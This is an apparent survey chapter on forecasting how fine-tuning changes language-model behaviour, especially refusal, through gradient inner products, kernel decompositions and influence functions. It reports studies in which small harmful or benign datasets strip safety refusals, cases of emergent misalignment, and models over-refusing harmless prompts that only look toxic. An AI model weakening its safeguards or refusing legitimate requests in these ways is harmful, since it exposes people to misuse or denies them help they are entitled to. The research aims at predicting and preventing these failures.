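# Using the structure of gradients to predict what fine-tuning will change

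## What fine-tuning does to a model and what it would mean to predict it

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a general language model on clinical notes. This usually improves the behaviour the developer had in mind, but it often changes other behaviours too, including the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Developers currently discover these side effects mostly by testing the model after training. Whether they could predict them earlier is an open research question. Much of the work on it starts from the gradient, the quantity that training uses to update the model, because anyone who has the model and the data can compute it before training begins.

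### Parameters, gradients and updates

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the whole list of them. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over the positions $t$ in the answer:

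$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Supervised fine-tuning uses a dataset $D$ of prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. The aim is to make those answers more probable, which amounts to lowering the loss, the average negative log-probability over the dataset:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L(\theta)$, is a list of slopes with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that one parameter grew slightly. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters therefore lowers the loss, and that subtraction is one gradient step:

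$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, and common optimisers such as Adam rescale each parameter's slope before applying it. An epoch is one pass through the dataset.

Suppose fine-tuning starts at weights $\theta_0$ and ends at $\theta_0 + \Delta\theta$. The update $\Delta\theta$ is the only change to the model, so it accounts for every effect of fine-tuning, wanted or unwanted. Predicting these effects perfectly would require knowing the update and how each behaviour responds to it. Gradients at $\theta_0$ give a first estimate of both, but only a local one, because the gradients change as the weights move.

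Supervised fine-tuning needs a written answer for every prompt, while preference training needs only a judgement about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model to these judgements and then train the language model to produce answers that score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods use a different objective from the supervised loss but still update the model in gradient steps.

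Many of the experiments in this field change the weights through a cheaper route, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. A model's weights come in large matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix $W_0$ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The rank $r$ is the number of independent directions in which the addition can act. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, $A$ and $B$ together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged until the first training step.

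Fine-tuning can work even when the update to each weight matrix has very low rank. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* later compared LoRA with full fine-tuning across ranks from 1 to 512. On small and medium-sized supervised datasets, LoRA matched full fine-tuning when its rank was high enough for the amount of data. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, even rank 1 was enough, which for a model with 8 billion parameters means training about 3 million numbers.

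### Refusal and how researchers measure it

A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives, including harmful requests. Safety training teaches it to refuse some of those requests by applying the methods just described to data in which the desired response is a refusal. Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for example, went through supervised training on instructions and then repeated rounds of RLHF on safety data.

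The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on harmless data, writes it as an average over a set $H$ of harmful prompts:

$$\text{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge marks the answer to } x \text{ as unsafe}\big]$$

The judge can be a person or a keyword filter, but it is usually another language model. The measured rate therefore depends on the prompts and the judge as well as on the model under test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates fail for this reason. They treat a rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, and two rates are comparable only if they are valid estimates of comparable quantities.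 Their examples concern attacks by prompting, but the warning applies equally to comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can change how accurately the judge scores the model's outputs.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) report an example of this in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. After they fine-tuned models on multiple-choice science questions, some models answered nearly everything, including harmful requests, with a single letter. The judge marked many of these replies as unsafe, even though a single letter can't help anyone commit a crime. The team also found that coherent answers can be harmless without being refusals. A model can respond to a harmful request with safe, general advice, which a strict refusal test counts as a failure.

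### The 2023 finding and the puzzle behind it

The modern study of the problem begins with Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on several kinds of data. To measure the damage, they wrote 330 harmful prompts, 30 for each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers graded 5.

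Fine-tuning on just ten openly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a policy brief on the same experiments, that the fine-tuned models also complied with kinds of request that the training had never covered. They infer that the training removed a general guardrail and exposed behaviour that was already there.

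The more puzzling result came from benign fine-tuning, where neither the data nor the intent is harmful. Alpaca and Dolly are popular general-purpose sets of instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct pairs instructions with images. One epoch on any of them weakened refusal:

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
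| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

(The starting rates differ within a model because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction placed before the conversation.)

These models are long out of date, but newer ones show the same effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, substantially weakened refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful data did. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found the same in models that take speech as input, where fine-tuning on specially selected subsets of harmless audio raised attack success from single digits to as much as 87%.

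Fine-tuning a model on maths can affect whether it refuses harmful requests, because the model computes maths answers and refusals with the same weights, and an update that improves one may change the other. A random update would be unlikely to affect refusal, since in a space of billions of parameters it is almost certain to lie nearly at right angles to any small set of directions that matter for safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the failure of this argument for fine-tuning as the central puzzle of the field. The argument assumes a random direction, but the direction of a fine-tuning update depends on the training task.

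Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations. The model might forget its safety training as it learns other things, or training for helpfulness might conflict directly with harmlessness. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones the model, Llama-3.2-1B, had written itself. Fine-tuning on those did far less damage than fine-tuning on the original answers. The damage therefore comes mainly from something in the content or form of the original answers, rather than from further training itself. It may be possible to predict, since the data can be inspected before training.

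### What counts as a prediction

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable definition. A forecaster receives a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure mode such as deception or flattery, and must state the probability that fine-tuning will meaningfully increase that failure. An increase is meaningful if it is statistically significant and exceeds the drift that the same model shows after harmless fine-tuning. Without the second condition, a forecaster would get credit for predicting noise. Only about 22% of the paper's test cases were positive, so always answering "no" would be right about 78% of the time. Researchers therefore commonly use the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gets an AUC of 0.5 however rare the positives are.

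Methods that their inventors call predictive differ a good deal in the information they require. An *advance forecast* uses the starting model and the data, but nothing from the fine-tuning run it predicts. It may also use earlier runs with other models or datasets, as Chen and colleagues' forecaster does.

A *trial-run forecast* extrapolates from a brief training run, which can make it much more accurate than a forecast from the dataset alone. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicted the score that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would reach on a general knowledge test after fine-tuning. Its typical error was 3.50 percentage points using only features of the dataset, and 1.47 with measurements from the first 100 training steps added. But *TuneAhead* predicted an ability, and side effects may develop at a different time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) followed models as they learned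 to write insecure code, a narrow kind of training that can lead to broad misbehaviour (emergent misalignment). In the runs where the misbehaviour appeared, on average 93% of the learning on the task was complete by the time it did. A trial run that ended just before that point would have shown a model that had nearly learned the task, with no misbehaviour.

An *after-the-fact explanation* needs the fine-tuned weights. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used gradients to connect insecure-code training examples with the harmful behaviour that followed, and reached an AUC of up to 0.865. They got that figure from gradients taken in models that were already misaligned, so they could not have computed it before fine-tuning. Such gradients are good evidence about what caused the change, and they can help a developer clean the data before fine-tuning again.

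Forecasts also differ in what they predict. The broadest target is which data will do the damage, either whole datasets or single examples within them. A method can rank datasets by risk quite well and still fail to predict which prompts the model will handle differently after fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning consistently reduced safety more in some categories than in others, with malware and fraud among the weaker ones, a pattern that an average hides. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that a model can stay within a limit on its average loss of safety while becoming less safe on a sizeable share of prompts, because gains on other prompts offset the losses.

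The direction of the change is also less certain than the 2023 results suggest. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned on GSM8K, the share of harmful answers from Llama-3.2-1B rose from 9.4% to 11.2%, while for Qwen-3-4b it fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B, harmfulness ended below its starting level on one set of prompts and above it on another. Llama-3.1-8B is also one of the two models in which *RefusalGuard* found substantial damage from the same maths data. A forecast of direction therefore has to specify which benchmark and judge it applies to.

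The size of the change is the hardest thing to predict, partly because training is random. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run five times, varying only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples, among other things. In the most extreme case, one copy of Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73% of unsafe requests and another with 82%, though some of that gap comes from randomness in generating the answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, suggests comparing runs with different seeds to judge how reliable a forecast is. When runs differ by nine points, a method that uses only the starting model and the data cannot be expected to predict a single run's result more precisely than that, though it may still predict the average over many runs.

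## Predicting a change from the inner product of two gradients

The simplest way to predict a side effect of fine-tuning uses two gradients, both taken at the starting weights. The gradient of the training loss determines the direction of the next update. The gradient of a behaviour, such as refusing a particular harmful request, measures how sensitive that behaviour is to each weight. We can combine them to estimate, before taking a training step, how it will change the behaviour.

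### Deriving the forecast

Write $f(\theta)$ for the log-probability that the model gives a chosen answer to a chosen prompt, for example a refusal to a request for malware. A Taylor expansion expresses the value of $f$ after an update in terms of its slopes before the update:

$$f(\theta_0+\Delta\theta) = f(\theta_0) + \nabla f(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top \nabla^2 f(\theta_0)\,\Delta\theta + \dots$$

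The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. The last term shown depends on curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. For a small enough update it hardly matters, because halving the update halves the first-order term but quarters the second-order one. A first-order prediction keeps only the inner product. Substituting one step of gradient descent, $\Delta\theta = -\eta\nabla L$, gives

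$$\Delta f \approx -\eta\,\nabla f(\theta_0)\cdot\nabla L(\theta_0)$$

The step that lowers the loss also makes the refusal less probable if the inner product is positive, and more probable if it is negative. If the two gradients are at right angles, their inner product is zero, and to first order the step does not change the refusal's probability.

Since the loss is an average over the dataset, the forecast is a sum with one term for each training example:

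$$\Delta f \approx \frac{\eta}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\nabla f(\theta_0)\cdot\nabla \log p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)$$

Training on an example strengthens refusal if the example's gradient points roughly the same way as the refusal gradient, and weakens it if the gradient points the opposite way. The same calculation can score single examples as well as whole datasets. It also works for any other answer with a log-probability, such as a correct maths solution or a misaligned reply. Influence functions start from these scores and correct them for curvature.

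### The optimiser is part of the forecast

Imagine a model with only two parameters. Its refusal gradient is $(2, -1)$, its training-loss gradient is $(0.1, 0.4)$ and the learning rate is 0.1. The inner product is $2\times 0.1 - 1\times 0.4 = -0.2$, so a step of plain gradient descent is predicted to raise the log-probability of refusal by 0.02. A model that refused 50% of the time would then refuse about 51% of the time.

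Most developers train with Adam, which divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. On the first step Adam has seen only the current gradient, so it divides each entry by its own absolute value, which leaves just the sign. Both parameters then move by the full 0.1, and the forecast reverses:

| Optimiser | Change in the two weights | Effect on refusal through the first weight | Through the second | Total |
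|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | (−0.01, −0.04) | −0.02 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Sign-based step | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

A fall of 0.1 would take the refusal rate from 50% to about 45%. The two forecasts disagree because of the first weight, which strongly affects refusal but barely affects the training loss. Plain gradient descent therefore hardly moves this weight, while Adam moves it as far as any other.

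Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, derived the matching formula for the early stage of Adam. It replaces the training gradient with its sign:

$$\Delta f \approx -\eta\,\nabla f(\theta_0)\cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla L(\theta_0)\big)$$

Malladi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning with steps that used only the sign of the gradient performed about as well as fine-tuning with Adam, so approximating Adam this way is reasonable for short runs. Later in training, Adam's steps depend on the whole history of gradients, and they cite a proof that no fixed formula of this kind covers that stage when batches are large.

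Sign steps also break two useful properties of the plain inner product. Under plain gradient descent, influence is symmetric, which *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) states as a theorem. In the example, a step of training on the task raises the log-probability of refusal by 0.02, and a step of training on refusal raises the log-probability of the task answer by the same amount. With sign steps, training on refusal raises the log-probability of the task answer by 0.03, but training on the task lowers that of refusal by 0.1. The influences of individual examples also no longer add up, because the sign of an average gradient is not the average of the signs. Scores computed from raw gradients therefore predict the effects of plain gradient descent, even if the model is then trained with Adam.

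LoRA causes less trouble. Malladi and colleagues proved that, under plain gradient descent and near-linear training, a LoRA of sufficient rank leaves the inner products between examples almost unchanged, because random projections roughly preserve inner products. Researchers can then use the much shorter LoRA gradients in place of the full ones. The theorem does not cover LoRA trained with Adam, the usual combination.

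### What passes from one prompt to another

The inner product is a single number, and it hides why training on one prompt affects another. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split it into three factors. Their starting point is the logits, the raw scores that a model computes for every token in its vocabulary before a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Let $x_u$ be a training prompt with target token $y_u$, and let $x_o$ be some other prompt. One gradient step on the training prompt changes the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens after $x_o$ by

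$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot\mid x_o) = -\eta\; A(x_o)\; K(x_o,x_u)\; G(x_u,y_u) + O(\eta^2)$$

The factor $G$ is the error signal. In ordinary supervised training, it equals the model's predicted probabilities minus the target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. If the model already gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, that token's entry is only −0.01 and the example barely changes the model. At a probability of 0.1, the entry is −0.9. This fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that training on answers the model had written itself did less damage. When the training tokens are random samples from the model's own predictions, the errors average to zero before the first training step.

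The factor $K$ is the empirical neural tangent kernel. Each entry is the inner product between the gradient of one logit after $x_o$ and the gradient of one logit after $x_u$. $K$ measures how similar two prompts are in training. When it is large, an update that corrects an error on one prompt also changes the predictions on the other. Two prompts can look quite different to a reader and still have a large $K$.

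The factor $A$ depends only on the model's current prediction for $x_o$. It converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, given that the probabilities must add up to one. Suppose the other two factors raise the logit of a refusal token by a small amount $\delta$ and leave the other logits alone. The token's log-probability then rises by $\delta$ times one minus its current probability, which is $0.5\,\delta$ if the model refuses half the time and $0.01\,\delta$ if it refuses 99% of the time.

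Ren and Sutherland first demonstrated the formula on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 raised the network's confidence in the answer "4" for other images of a 4. It also wrongly raised confidence in "4" for images of a 9, which share much of their shape with a 4, but had little effect on images that looked different. Over many steps these small changes accumulated, so the network also gave extra probability to "9" when shown a 4.

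For whole answers, the formula sums the contributions from every position in the training text, and the kernel then depends on the answers as well as the prompts. Ren and Sutherland used this to suggest how fine-tuning can strengthen some hallucinations. Learning the answer to question B can raise the probability of phrases from that answer when the user asks question A.

Preference training behaves differently because it also pushes some answers down. In DPO, the error signal contains a push towards the preferred answer and an equal push away from the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland showed that most of the probability removed from the rejected answer goes to whichever token was already the most probable, rather than to the preferred answer. They call this the squeezing effect and proved it for simple softmax classifiers. It is strongest when the rejected answer was already improbable. In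 their experiments, the probability of the preferred answer eventually fell, along with that of every alternative they tracked. A developer who looked only at the preferred and rejected answers would therefore not see where the probability had gone.

The decomposition also extends to reinforcement learning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) applied it to GRPO, which scores groups of sampled answers against each other. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) separated the kernel into one part that comes from the model's final internal features and another that comes from how those features change with the weights. The features were similar across unrelated texts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. (Cosine similarity is the inner product of two lists after scaling both to length one.) When feature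 inner products are never negative, the first part of the kernel always boosts the rewarded token most, whatever the prompt. Some of the influence between two prompts is therefore not specific to them, and a positive kernel value need not mean that they have anything particular in common.

### An application to refusal

Safety training gives a direct test of the kernel, because models trained to refuse toxic prompts often refuse harmless ones too. A model that has learned to reject violent requests may also reject a question about how to kill a Python process. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B then refused more than 90% of toxic prompts, and Qwen2.5-1.5B refused about 75%. All three also refused more than 20% of prompts that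 only looked toxic.

The team measured the size of the kernel between 25 toxic prompts, 25 that only looked toxic and 25 ordinary ones. Between the toxic and seemingly toxic prompts, it was high from the start of safety training and stayed roughly stable to the end. This stability is useful for prediction, because a quantity that hardly changes during training can be measured beforehand. But the size of a kernel has no sign, so a large value can mean that two groups of prompts will move strongly together or strongly apart. The other factors determine the direction.

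A further experiment by Lu and colleagues strengthens the evidence for the causal link. Before safety training, they added a stage that pushed apart the model's internal representations of toxic and seemingly toxic prompts, which under their assumptions also lowers the kernel between them. Models with this extra stage refused fewer harmless prompts and kept most of their safety. However, the stage also changes the model in other ways, and the measurements cover only the first token of each answer.

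### How long the linear picture lasts

The derivation covers only one of the hundreds or thousands of steps in a fine-tune. Tomihari treats the $O(\eta^2)$ remainder as negligible because developers use small learning rates and clip large gradients. That argument is sound for the error within each step. If a developer halves the learning rate and doubles the number of steps, the sum of these errors falls by about half.

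A forecast made before fine-tuning has another source of error, which a smaller learning rate does not remove. It uses the gradients at the starting weights for the entire run, but the gradients may be different by the end, even if each step is small. Recomputing them during the run would fix this, but then the full forecast could not be made before fine-tuning starts.

Malladi and colleagues tested the frozen version on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, with 16 or 64 training examples per class. A predictor built only from gradients at the starting weights came close to real fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. On eight of those 12, fine-tuning itself also looked linear, meaning that the kernel stayed roughly constant and a linear extrapolation from the starting weights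 to the fine-tuned ones recovered at least half of the improvement.

Half is a generous threshold, as Malladi and colleagues acknowledge by asking readers to look at the underlying numbers. With 16 examples per class on TREC, a question-sorting task, fine-tuning reached 80% accuracy and the gradient-based predictor reached 56%. The prompt for that task was only a colon, which gave little indication of what to fill in. In their theory, fine-tuning stays linear when the pretrained model can already nearly do the task and its weights need to change little. On AG News, a set of news articles to sort by topic, the predictor worked but fine-tuning with Adam was not linear. They attribute this to the learning rate that gave the best accuracy, which was too large for the linear approximation to hold.

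More recent work has tried to say how far the real model can stray. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty of strength $\lambda$ that pulls the weights back towards their starting values. They then proved a limit on the gap between the fine-tuned model $f_t$ and its linear approximation $\bar f_t$ after training time $t$:

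$$\|f_t - \bar f_t\| \le b\left(t - \frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\right)$$

The constant $b$ grows with the initial error and with the model's sensitivity to its weights. The limit loosens as training goes on, so the guarantee is most useful for short runs. The guarantee also assumes squared error and plain gradient descent, but the experiments used the usual loss and a version of Adam.

Those experiments, on RoBERTa-base with LoRA, only partly support the idea that staying close to the starting weights keeps a model linear. On a grammar task, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut the gap from 1.47 to 1.12 with no loss of accuracy. On a sentiment task, a light penalty of 0.1 reduced how far the weights moved from 2.52 to 1.59, but the gap widened from 2.79 to 3.40. The gap fell clearly below its original level only under much stronger penalties.

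For models of a more current size, the best evidence concerns the kernel's direction. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA to judge the sentiment of financial text. They treated each kernel matrix as one long list of numbers and found that the cosine similarity between the kernel during training and the kernel at the start stayed above 0.99. The kernel changed in overall size but kept nearly the same pattern. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* describes this as the weaker form of stability that Ren and Sutherland had also checked, in which the relative influence of one example on others stays about the same.

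Even at a cosine of 0.99, the bound that Wang and colleagues derive allows each step to deviate by up to about 14% of the largest change the starting kernel could produce. The cosine is also an average over many pairs of inputs, so it can hide large errors in a few of them. If a kernel has 10,000 entries, all equal to 1, reversing the sign of 20 of them still gives a cosine of 0.996. If those 20 entries linked maths problems to harmful requests, the forecast for refusal would be wrong despite the high cosine. Nobody in this study measured entries of that kind, because the aim was to improve performance on the training task.

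The starting kernel was useful for that aim. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 examples from a specialist field, such as medicine or law, and used the kernel to choose 9,000 helpful ones from a general collection of 1.8 million. Training on the combined data raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score by 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 for the specialist examples alone. Randomly chosen general data also helped, so only part of the gain came from the kernel's selection. The result shows that inner products at the starting weights can be used to rank data by its wanted effects, which is easier than predicting the size of an unwanted one.

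### When a local change has to spread

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that, under certain conditions, gradient descent cannot teach a large model a small dataset without changing anything else, even though the model has far more parameters than the dataset has examples. They define spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on some other set of inputs, such as harmful requests.

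The proof has three steps. To correct its errors on the fine-tuning examples, the model must move its weights by at least some minimum distance. Gradient descent builds that movement almost entirely out of the gradients of the examples, so it stays close to the space those gradients span. If every direction in that space affects the outputs on the other inputs, then those outputs have to change. Up to a constant $c$, the result is

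$$\text{spillover} \ge c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r_0\|}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

Here $\|r_0\|$ is the size of the initial errors on the fine-tuning examples, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest change in the model's outputs on those examples that a unit change in the weights can produce. The overlap $\gamma$ measures how much the model's outputs on the other inputs change when the weights move along the direction in the space of training gradients that changes them least. If even one direction in that space leaves those outputs unchanged, $\gamma$ is zero and the theorem does not guarantee spillover.

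The argument explains why keeping updates small does not by itself prevent spillover. In the team's experiments with a small attention network, penalizing weight movement made the weights move much less, but spillover stayed large wherever the overlap was large. Spillover also grew as the other inputs moved further from the training data. However, the distant inputs in that experiment were larger too, and in a linear model larger inputs make the outputs more sensitive to the weights.

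The theorem is at most suggestive for language models. It assumes squared error, near-linear training and few examples. It also weakens as the dataset grows, because a larger space of gradients is more likely to contain a harmless direction. The experiments used artificial data and tiny models, and Awasthi and colleagues say that real fine-tuning still needs a detailed study. The bound covers only the size of the change in outputs, so it doesn't distinguish a model that became more cautious from one that became less cautious.

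### Extrapolating from a short trial run

If the starting gradients become outdated as training changes the model, one remedy is to find out where training is heading and take gradients further along that path. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses this idea to predict which parts of a model will matter for a task after fine-tuning. Ordinary interpretability methods examine the model as it is, and before fine-tuning it may not yet have a mechanism for the new task.

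Their method scores each component by how much the output would change if its activity were replaced with activity from an altered input. They then run a very small fine-tune, one pass over 1% of the data at 1% of the normal learning rate, and take the resulting shift in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, as the direction of training. With $S(\theta)$ for the gradient of a component's score, the forecast is

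$$\text{score after} \approx \text{score before} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(\theta_0) + S(\theta_0 + k\,\Delta\theta)\big]\cdot k\,\Delta\theta$$

The multiplier $k$ scales the small shift up to the length of a full fine-tune. Averaging the gradients at the two ends of the path partly accounts for how the gradient changes along it, which a purely first-order prediction leaves out. The right length isn't known in advance, so the researchers average over ten values of $k$, drawn from a range that depends on the task.

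They judged the forecasts mainly by how useful they were for choosing which weights to train. On arithmetic problems, they fine-tuned only the 20% of Mistral-7B's weights that a method ranked highest. Choosing the weights at random gave 44% accuracy, and ranking them by their scores in the untrained model gave 56%. Scores measured after the trial run gave 87%, and extrapolated scores gave 99%. Most of the gain came from the trial run, and extrapolation added a smaller amount that grew on harder problems. As a more direct check, they compared the predicted ranking with the one in a fully fine-tuned model. A trial run on 1% of the data predicted this ranking better than one on 10%, but one or two examples were too few.

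This is a trial-run forecast, despite the claim that it uses only the weights from before fine-tuning. It also predicts where the trained skill will sit in the model, and predicting a side effect on refusal would need its own score and test.

### Where the forecast breaks

A first-order forecast can badly underestimate how much fine-tuning will weaken a firmly trained refusal. Suppose a model refuses a request 99% of the time, and fine-tuning lowers the logit for refusal by 5 while leaving the others unchanged. The first-order forecast is that the log-probability falls by 0.05, which gives a refusal rate of about 94%. The true rate would be about 40%. The forecast is wrong because the log-probability barely responds to the logit when the model is almost certain to refuse, but responds more strongly as that certainty falls. Forecasting the log-odds of refusal would help in this case, because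 they change by the same amount as the logit. More generally, *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the first-order term is close to zero for abilities a model has already mastered, so curvature determines most of what the model forgets.

Curvature also matters over many steps, since it can lead training to change weights that the first gradient barely affected. Some side effects appear late in training, as in the insecure-code runs.

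Long answers raise a separate difficulty. The formula needs a fixed piece of text whose log-probability it can follow, but an attack success rate depends on whatever the model happens to write and on a judge's verdict. In principle the rate has a gradient too:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[J(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

$J(y)$ is 1 if the judge marks the answer unsafe and 0 otherwise, and the average is over answers sampled from the model. Estimating this average requires unsafe answers, which a safe model almost never produces. For example, Llama-2-7b-Chat initially gave a harmful answer to only one of 330 prompts (0.3%).

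Researchers therefore tend to track a proxy, such as the probability of a standard refusal. This can mislead, because a model that learns to be brief may drop its usual apology but still refuse. Small changes also compound over long outputs. If fine-tuning raises the log-probability of each token in a 200-token answer by 0.02, the whole answer becomes about 55 times more probable. Much of the evidence for linear forecasts avoids these problems by using very short outputs. Malladi and colleagues predicted one missing word, Lu and colleagues looked at the first token of a reply, and the tests on Mistral-7B used tasks with tightly controlled answers, often a single token long.

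## Influence functions and what they estimate

The inner product of two gradients predicts the effect of one small training step. An influence function instead estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more and training then continued until the model converged again. This change also depends on the rest of the training data, which strongly constrains some weights and barely constrains others. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s to find data points with an outsized effect on a fitted model, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

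### Deriving the curvature correction

Suppose the weights $\theta^*$ minimise the average training loss $L(\theta)$. Giving one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ changes the objective to $L(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell_z(\theta)$, where $\ell_z$ is the loss on $z$. The minimum moves to a new point $\theta(\epsilon)$, where the gradient of the new objective is zero:

$$\nabla L(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell_z(\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

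Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ and then setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives the rate at which the minimum moves:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla\ell_z = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell_z$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which measures curvature. The last step is to multiply by the gradient of the loss on a query $q$, for example a request for malware paired with a refusal:

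$$\frac{d\ell_q}{d\epsilon} = -\,\nabla\ell_q^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_z$$

The influence score is the product without its minus sign. If the score is positive, extra weight on $z$ lowers the loss on $q$, which makes the refusal more probable. Removing $z$ from a dataset of $N$ examples corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/N$, so the formula predicts that the loss on $q$ will rise by the score divided by $N$.

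The correction can reverse the sign of the estimate. For example, suppose a model has two weights and a Hessian of diag(10, 0.1), so the training loss curves sharply along the first weight and gently along the second. The training gradient is $(1, 0.1)$, and the query gradient, often called the test gradient, is $(1, -0.5)$.

| Score | First weight | Second weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inner product | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.05 | 0.95 |
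| Corrected by the inverse Hessian | 1 / 10 = 0.1 | −0.05 / 0.1 = −0.5 | −0.4 |

The plain inner product predicts that upweighting $z$ helps the query, while the influence score predicts that it hurts. The first weight has the larger training gradient, but the other training examples limit it to a short distance. They constrain the second weight little, so it moves ten times as far.

Both predictions are correct, but for different lengths of training. In this idealised model, with plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, the extra weight on $z$ helps the query if training lasts less than about 220 steps and harms it if training lasts longer.

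The derivation assumes a single minimum at which $H$ has an inverse. Neural networks break both assumptions, since their loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. A large $\lambda$ also makes differences in curvature matter less, which moves the score closer to the plain inner product. In the example, the score becomes positive again when $\lambda$ is above about 0.42.

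### Making the correction affordable

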